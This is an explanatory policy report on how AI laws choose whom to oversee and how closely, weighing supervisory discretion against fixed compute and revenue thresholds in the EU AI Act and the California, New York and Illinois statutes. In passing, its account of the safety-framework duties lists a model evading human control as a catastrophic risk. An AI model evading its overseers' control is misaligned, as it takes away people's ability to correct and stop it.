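# Supervisory discretion and fixed thresholds in the oversight of AI developers of different sizes

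## Two decisions: whom to oversee and how closely

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must choose which developers a law applies to and how much it requires of each. A legislature can make these choices in the law itself by setting a bright-line threshold, a fixed number such as an amount of computation or yearly revenue. Or it can give a public authority supervisory discretion, the power to decide case by case. Bank regulators have long relied on discretion, while the first American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rely mainly on fixed thresholds.

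AI developers differ greatly in size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). By contrast, a hypothetical firm of twelve people downloads a model that another company has published for anyone to use, trains it further on chemistry papers, and sells the result to industrial laboratories for $3 million a year. This firm is a downstream developer, meaning that it modifies or builds on a model that another firm trained.

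The first company has some 27,000 times the revenue of the second. Its models are also far more capable, and a fault in them affects far more people. But the small firm's further training may have removed the safeguards that kept the original model from helping someone make a poison, and no one could tell that from the firm's accounts.

Coverage is whether the law applies to the twelve-person firm at all, and intensity is how much the firm then has to do and how closely an authority watches it. People who argue about small developers often treat these as one question. If a twelve-person firm cannot afford a yearly audit, that is a good reason to exempt it from the audit but a much weaker reason to exempt it from the law, since coverage might involve no more than registering and reporting accidents. The principle of proportionality, that duties and scrutiny should match a firm's size, complexity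 and risk, applies to both decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats proportionality as a mark of well-designed regulation.

A law can make each decision by numerical threshold or leave it to a supervisor's judgement, which gives four combinations. A law that uses thresholds for both covers every developer above one threshold and puts extra duties on those above a second, as the California and New York laws do. A law can also use a threshold to determine which developers are covered but let a supervisor decide how closely to oversee each one. The supervisor might then inspect one developer every month and another every three years. Under a third arrangement, an authority names developers individually, which is known as designation, and each designated developer has the same fixed list of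 duties. Under the fourth, the authority decides both whom to oversee and how closely.

The established model for oversight by judgement is prudential supervision, in which governments continuously oversee the soundness and risk management of banks and insurers. Examiners read a bank's internal papers, question its managers, assess its risks and can demand changes before anything has gone wrong. Banking offers more guidance on how closely to oversee AI developers than on which ones to oversee, because a bank needs a licence to operate and its supervisor therefore already knows it exists.

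The most common measure for fixed thresholds in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for decimals. One modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 of these a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy ten thousand chips for nearly four months, even if they ran without pause. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, made the early case for this measure, arguing that compute correlated strongly with a model's capabilities and was fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would exempt smaller developers without anyone having to decide which developers counted as small.

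Compute is one of several measures a threshold could use. Bommasani and colleagues group the possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer (its headcount, say), the resources used to build the model, the model's performance on tests, or its impact, such as the number of users. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can't get test results until there is a model to test. The number of users is known only after release, so a threshold based on it comes too late to impose duties on how the model is trained.

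There is also some disagreement about whether the law should apply to firms or to models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a highly influential model, and a threshold based on headcount or total revenue may cover a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a law can place its duties on firms and still select those firms by a measure specific to AI.

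A law is under-inclusive when it leaves out developers or models that pose significant risks, and over-inclusive when it covers ones that do not. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, compares these errors to a test's false negatives and false positives. It notes that a cautious government will tolerate more false positives than a permissive one, which will tolerate more false negatives. Any fixed threshold produces some of each, because most risks rise gradually rather than jumping at a cutoff, and because the threshold has to use something measurable as a proxy for danger, which often can't be measured. A supervisor with discretion can still make both errors, because they may be deceived, too timid or too busy.

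### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the choice between a number and a judgement the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the Harvard economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992), gives the economic account that most later work starts from. It distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Somebody works out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an official or a court works out what a standard requires afterwards, for the case at hand.

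The costs follow from the timing. A rule is expensive to write, because the legislature must study the problem in advance, but cheap to apply. A standard is cheap to write and expensive to apply, and the expense falls on two parties: the authority that has to judge each case, and the firm that has to guess, usually with paid advice, how the authority will judge. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time it comes into play, while a standard costs S and s, with R larger than S and s larger than r. Over N cases the rule is cheaper when

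N > (R − S) / (s − r).

With invented figures of 500 upfront and 1 per case for the rule, and 100 upfront and 9 per case for the standard, the rule has the lower total after 50 cases, which is why frequency matters. Variety matters because it raises R. If the cases are unlike each other, the drafter must foresee many kinds, some of which will never occur, whereas an authority applying a standard studies only the ones that do.

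On this reasoning, a standard seems to suit the largest AI laboratories, which are few, differ from one another, and build systems that change within months. A rule better suits downstream developers, who are numerous and often do much the same thing. But Kaplow points out that when firms can easily learn what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. *From Principles to Rules* similarly argues that AI developers need to be able to tell whether a regulation covers a system before they have to comply, and for some duties that means before training begins. Using a numerical threshold to decide whom to oversee, and judgement to decide how closely, would respect both points, at least for the largest firms.

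Kaplow also separates timing from detail. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, as long as its content is set in advance. A compute threshold with different values for language models and protein models, and an exception for academic research, would still be a rule. The crudeness of a single number is therefore an objection to that number, and it supports discretion only if a better rule would take too much work to write or would go out of date too soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, gives some reason to fear the latter, as it warns that a measure that works today may work less well in a year.

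### Exempting small firms

Economists use the term "tiering" for regulation that puts lighter requirements on smaller firms. The standard justification is that compliance has economies of scale. A firm must read the regulation, hire someone who understands it and set up its records however many customers it has, so the cost per unit of business falls as the firm grows. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modeled a regulator that taxes a harmful activity, where collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the agency, and firms differ in managerial talent. They showed that with economies of scale in compliance, a tiered scheme can, in certain circumstances, be Pareto-superior to a uniform one, meaning somebody gains and nobody loses.

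The law professor C. Steven Bradford put the argument more simply in 2004. In the model that Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, sets out, complying has a fixed cost FC plus a variable cost of α for each unit of a firm's size, while the benefit of regulating the firm is β for each unit. Regulation does more harm than good for any firm smaller than

FC / (β − α).

If FC is $200,000, α is one cent per dollar of revenue and β is three cents, the cut-off is $10 million. Regulating the twelve-person chemistry firm would cost $230,000 and bring $90,000 in benefits, so the law should exempt it.

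Another law professor, Richard Pierce, had objected that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation exists to prevent. Bradford answers that this changes the size of the best exemption and does not remove the case for one. As a firm shrinks towards nothing, the benefit of regulating it shrinks towards nothing too, while the fixed cost stays where it is, so at some size the cost must win. (Bradford is less categorical once the cost of running the exemption itself enters the sum.)

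The answer works for minimum wages and smokestacks but is doubtful for AI, because it depends on the benefit of regulation shrinking to nothing as firms get smaller. A model can be dangerous even if its owner has few employees and little revenue, so part of the benefit may not depend on size. If regulating even the smallest firm brought a one-in-ten-thousand chance of averting a $5 billion disaster, that part alone would be worth $500,000, more than the whole fixed cost, and no firm would be small enough to exempt. Whether to exempt small firms then depends on the probability, which nobody knows precisely and which is surely near zero for most firms that adapt a model to answer customers' questions. The intensity of oversight also affects the cut-off. Replacing an audit with a short form, for instance, reduces FC, which lowers the cut-off and makes it worthwhile to cover smaller firms.

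*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) supports exemptions less strongly than earlier work. In its model, regulated and exempt firms both cause harm, but exempt firms cause more per unit of output. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is, whereas Brock and Evans had assumed that the government could see each firm's type. When the law exempts every firm below a certain output, the most efficient firms stay above the threshold and comply, the least efficient stay well below it, and those in between cut production to exactly the threshold.

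That last response lets the firm escape the rules, and it can either raise or lower total harm. Imagine a regulated firm that makes 100 units and does 2 of harm with each, 200 in all. If it shrinks to an exempt limit of 60 units and then does 3 of harm with each, total harm falls to 180. If the limit is 80 units, the same 3 of harm per unit raises the total to 240. So the incentive to shrink below a limit can be too weak as well as too strong.

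Kaplow also finds, surprisingly, that higher compliance costs need not justify a larger exemption, and that the best exemption can be zero however high those costs are. This is because a firm that is undecided between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption would save as much on compliance as it would lose in profit from sales. When a slightly higher threshold leads that firm to shrink, these amounts cancel out, and the net effect on society is the change in harm. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firm is undecided.

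Two further points in Kaplow's paper apply to AI with little adjustment. The first is that exemptions shift activity towards exempt firms. Kaplow cites evidence from Becker and Henderson that production in the United States moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality suffered. The second is that small firms are often judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the damage they do, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains them less. Lawyers commonly give this as a reason to regulate in advance, yet the law often exempts the firms most likely to be judgment-proof. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an Australian Treasury article, find that tiering can raise the net benefit of a regulation but can also discourage small firms from growing past the threshold.

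### An invented example: 100 developers

An example with invented figures weighs the two kinds of error against the effort of judgement. Of 100 developers, 10 are dangerous. Society loses 50 units for each dangerous developer left uncovered, 1 for each harmless developer covered, and 0.5 for each review by a supervisor.

| Method | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered | Reviews | Total loss |
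|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 2 × 50 = 100 | 12 × 1 = 12 | none | 112 |
| Supervisor reviews all 100 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 105 |
| Supervisor reviews 40 at random | 6.4 × 50 = 320 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 342 |

In the last row, the supervisor examines 40 developers drawn at random, which on average include 4 of the 10 dangerous ones. It overlooks a tenth of the dangerous developers it examines, or 0.4, and never examines the other 6, so it misses 6.4 in total. It wrongly covers 5 in 90 of the harmless developers it examines, the same share as before, which comes to 2 of the 36.

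Supervisory discretion does slightly better than a fixed threshold when the supervisor can review every developer, but it can do much worse when the supervisor can't. The expected loss with n reviews is 500 − 3.95n, so discretion does better only if the supervisor has enough staff to review at least 99 of the 100 developers.

These results depend on the assumption that the line takes no resources to apply, although in practice somebody has to check what firms report. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if firms alone determine whether it covers them, and cite New York's experience with an earlier AI law. The example also assumes that developers do not rearrange their business to avoid coverage, that the supervisor is as accurate on its hundredth review as on its first, and that covering a dangerous developer removes the danger entirely, so the example leaves out the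 decision of how closely to oversee each developer.

The results also depend heavily on the loss assigned to covering a harmless developer. If it is 1, covering everybody without any review gives the lowest total loss, 90. If it is 2, covering everybody gives a loss of 180, compared with 124 for the line and 110 for the full set of reviews. Most of the loss in the last row, though, comes from the random draw. If the supervisor could choose 40 developers that included all ten dangerous ones, and still overlooked one of them, the loss would be about 72.

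## What the compute and revenue thresholds count

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that set thresholds for advanced AI using training compute, and the three states also use revenue. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Once a general-purpose model passes that amount, the Act presumes that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model "with systemic risk". The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

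The states' threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect at the start of 2027, though Illinois delays its heaviest duties until 2028.

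Congress has set no threshold of its own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the figure of 10^26 (DLA Piper, 2025), but that order is no longer in force. Congress also hasn't pre-empted, or overridden, the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

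### What goes into the compute total

The states' compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification. The statutes do not mention other computing a developer does while building a model, such as failed experiments, safety testing and generating artificial training data.

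The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover these cases. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, although they do not bind developers. As a general rule, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer keeps private, even the samples it discards. It excludes compute used to test the model, or to run experiments that improved the model only through what staff learned from them. The table applies these rules to one model, with invented figures.

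| Use of compute | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Counts towards the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments | 1.0 | No |
| Original training run | 7.0 | Yes |
| Generating private artificial data | 1.5 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score outputs | 0.3 | No |
| Safety testing | 0.2 | No |
| Total | 12.0 | 10.5 |

The original run is well under 10^25 FLOP, but the countable total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the model crosses the threshold. If the developer made its artificial data public, the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate it would not count, because the guidelines exclude public data. The total would then fall to 9 × 10^24.

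The guidelines also make an exclusion for distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the smaller model's total, so a distilled model can have much of the large model's ability and still have a low count.

Developers do not have to measure any of this exactly. The guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and they describe two. One starts from the hardware:

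C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and training involves about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, P must count only those used for each token.

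Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25. The guidelines rate Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. By the hardware method, ten thousand of these chips running at half that speed would take 84 days to train the larger model.

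### When a run counts, and whose revenue

The EU expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act, developers can know this early because they allocate chips well in advance. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must still track total compute during and after training.

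California and New York count planned compute, because they define a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute. A firm that begins a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day. A firm that plans for 9 × 10^25 isn't, but it becomes one if it later decides to do enough reinforcement learning to pass the threshold. Illinois left out the words about intention. Its law applies to someone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the required compute, which leaves some doubt about whether an unfinished run counts.

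The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, so it can spend its year of fastest growth in the lower tier.

Revenue means gross revenue from any business, including that of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any person or firm that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A car maker with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, even if its AI earned nothing. Bommasani and colleagues' worry about manufacturers matters less under these laws, because a firm must first pass the compute threshold. If a technology company takes a 20% stake in a start-up, the start-up has to add the company's revenue only if the stake amounts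 to control, which the statutes do not define.

### What each tier owes

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Roughly 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training data |
| EU, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
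| States, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | A short public report with each new frontier model; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| States, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | The duties above, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on risks from internal use |

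The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the guidelines and is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

In the three states, an ordinary frontier developer's public report gives only basic information: the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

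A large frontier developer must also have a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The framework must also cover security against theft of the model, the use of outside assessors, and the developer's own criteria for deciding when a model has become dangerous. The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change.

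The law then penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The two thresholds determine which developers must write a framework, but each developer chooses most of its framework's requirements, so neither a fixed number nor a supervisor determines how strict they are.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the scheme's running costs. New York gives this work to an office in its financial regulator. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits are due from January 2028, and a firm that qualifies as large after that date has a 90-day grace period.

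The penalties differ far more than the duties do. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but none of the three statutes sets a fine for it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, fines in the EU can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion.

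### Three models under the four laws

The 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is a general-purpose model in the EU but is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Its developer must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The developer could use another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning or synthetic data before the model reached the threshold. In the three states, the model is at about a sixteenth of the threshold. The states' reporting and framework duties would not cover it even if its developer were one of the largest AI companies, because those duties apply only to a company's frontier models.

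The model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than three times the EU's threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer has no duties for the same model in California, New York or Illinois.

A start-up with $5 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the same obligations in the EU as the largest companies, because the AI Act's systemic-risk test does not depend on revenue. In the three states it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish the short report and report incidents but does not need a safety framework or audit. If a company with $30 billion in revenue bought control of it, the start-up would immediately become a large frontier developer, because the buyer's revenue for the previous year would count.

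A start-up like this is small only in revenue. The training run would cost about $225 million, assuming H100 chips running at half speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour. Many AI companies raise money from investors long before they earn much from customers, and the revenue test does not count that money.

### The case for fixed thresholds

California's SB 53 contains much of the case for fixed thresholds. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Under the law's list of considerations, the department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them.

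An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Legislature removed that power and kept the decision for itself, so an official can't move the threshold while a developer is halfway through a training run. Developers have less assurance in the EU, where the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that a review of the figure was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but that by April it had not committed to a change.

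Developers gain most from certainty when they are about to commit money. The firm with the 400-billion-parameter model can work out in a few minutes which laws will apply, and it can hire people to meet the EU's duties during training. The regulator also gets time to prepare. If the firm notifies the Commission before an 84-day training run starts, officials have nearly three months before the model is finished.

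Compute is also easier to measure than what a model can do. When the Commission defined a general-purpose model, it concluded that it could not write a precise list of the tasks such a model must perform. It chose compute because that combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission conceded that this number is "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

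This certainty weakens only close to the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with the 30% error that the guidelines allow, may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. Deciding what "contributed" to a model's capabilities also takes judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. None of the three examples is close enough to the threshold for a 30% error to matter.

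Checking the figures is a bigger problem. The state laws require nothing from a firm that says it is below 10^26, so an authority that doubts the firm's arithmetic has no filing to check. The EU is in a better position because its lower tier requires developers of ordinary general-purpose models to record the compute they used and show the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. Many open-source developers are exempt, however.

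The cost of training also keeps most small firms below the compute thresholds. On the same assumptions about chips and rent, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million and one of 10^26 about $112 million. The states' revenue test also gives relief to firms that can afford the run but have little revenue. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that these companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might then have to pass another law.

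## How well the thresholds track risk, and how they age

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it tend to be more dangerous than those below it. The main evidence that they are comes from scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to how well it performs. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less evenly. The models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

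Scaling laws don't single out 10^25 or 10^26 operations, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They discuss SB 1047, a California bill with the same threshold, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the models that came after GPT-4.

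Compute also doesn't reflect what happens to a model after it is built. Bommasani and colleagues note that risk depends partly on how a developer distributes a model and how widely people adopt it. They add that different kinds of model, such as text and image models, use vastly different amounts of compute, so a single threshold can't indicate the same level of risk for all of them.

### Compute as a first filter

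Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute with these faults in view. They considered it the most suitable measure then available, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can work it out early, and outsiders can verify it. But they wanted it to decide only which models deserve a closer look. Tests of the model would then decide which safeguards it needs. (Verification remains more of a possibility than a practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's Act nor President Biden's order created an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report.)

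The practical argument for using compute as a filter is that the alternatives cost more. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) points out that a law based directly on dangerous capabilities would require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such danger. Large companies could afford these tests, but many start-ups could not. The number of users, another possible criterion, tracks a model's performance less well than compute does.

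Bommasani and colleagues, who are more critical, also think compute works best as an initial screen that takes little effort to apply. Later tests can clear a harmless model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but they can't catch a dangerous model below that threshold, because nobody tests it. So a threshold used only as a screen should be low, and the duties it triggers should be light.

Crossing the EU's threshold triggers the full systemic-risk duties straight away, unless the developer rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. This makes each false positive expensive and gives developers and their governments a reason to want a higher threshold.

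### Compute spent after training

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* rejected the idea more firmly. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore gains from inference, the computing a model does each time somebody uses it.

Events soon supported the point about inference. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks when it reasoned for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Nearly every other leading developer then adopted the same approach.

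Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far extra inference compute can replace training compute. A developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference compute can usually reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They warn that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and that the substitution works only within limits.

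The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in training. On the hundredfold estimate, it could match a model trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times the states' threshold. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations. If chips run at half speed and cost $2 an hour, that answer costs about a sixtieth of a cent, and one using a thousand times as much inference costs about 16 cents. Real costs would be higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

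The threshold is a worse guide to misuse by a determined person than to the effects of everyday use. An extra 16 cents per question would be too expensive for a company that answers a billion questions a day, but someone who wants one design for a toxin could easily pay it, even for thousands of attempts.

Developers can also save compute during training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can cut the compute for a new one by up to a factor of ten. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves 20% to 76%. The Biden order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The state laws count fine-tuning but not inference.

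Transformer suggests counting inference too. But inference depends on what customers do after release, so a developer could no longer calculate before training whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a model keeps learning while people use it, a law might have to treat all of that use as training. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a widely used model's inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training, so the total would reflect popularity more than ability.

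### Ageing in both directions

A fixed threshold becomes too low in one sense and too high in another. Training methods improve, so each year a developer needs less compute to produce a given ability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. If a model needed C₀ operations at the start, a model of equal ability t months later needs

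C₀ / 2^(t/9).

Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The table projects both rates from a hypothetical starting point at which the largest training run uses exactly 10^25 FLOP.

| Time elapsed | Compute needed to match the original model | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 18 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
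| 3 years | 6.3 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |

After three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many models far behind the frontier. It also leaves out models with the abilities that once seemed to justify it, because developers can now produce them with a sixteenth of the compute. Frontier growth and efficiency gains could both slow, and reasoning models have made "equal ability" harder to define, but the threshold would keep its meaning only if both trends stopped.

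Ball described this dilemma in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold begins to cover start-ups, so legislators have to raise it. But raising it exempts small models that are catching up with old large ones. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key tests.

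Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If legislators mainly want to watch the newest and least understood models, they should raise it as the frontier advances. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, they should lower it as models with that ability get cheaper to build. Pistillo and colleagues partly reconcile these aims by arguing that careful work at the frontier may give society time to build defences before the same abilities spread. That is a reason to concentrate on the frontier if someone builds those defences.

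Successive versions of SB 1047 included corrections for each kind of ageing. The final bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, so its effective threshold would have risen as chips became cheaper. If the price of chip time halved from the $2 an hour assumed here, $100 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A draft from May 2024 also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, that clause would have reached models trained with 10^25 operations after two and a half years. It would have kept the threshold in line with the danger, but it would also have covered more developers every year and required each one to predict its model's performance.

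### How many models pass the threshold

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only one model that had officially passed 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, along with a few that probably had, such as GPT-4. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which also uses Epoch's data, reports about 30 such models as of April 2025, two of them above 10^26.

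These counts are partly guesses. For some language models, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and for some image and video models, from measures such as users' preferences. The law treats compute as a sign of ability, but Epoch's count, the best public one, is sometimes itself inferred from ability. So a regulator can't treat the count as a check on what developers report.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. The number of models above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, has already grown similarly, from 11 in 2020 to 81 by 2024, according to Epoch AI.

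The number of models overstates the number of firms, since one developer may release several large models a year. The number of models matters less in the three states, where most duties fall on the developer, than in the EU, where each model needs its own notification and evaluation. Epoch AI still concludes that any compute-based law must either accommodate many qualifying models or raise its threshold over time.

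### Who can move the thresholds

The EU has the quicker procedure for changing its threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But the Act sets no formula or deadline for reviewing the threshold, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

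France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. A study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews with advice from expert groups. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objected more fundamentally that one-dimensional thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on the technical method a firm uses.

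According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 and moved the criteria for systemic risk down its list. Bertuzzi reported that in April tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. In September 2026, Ansari listed the threshold as in force, still at 10^25 FLOP.

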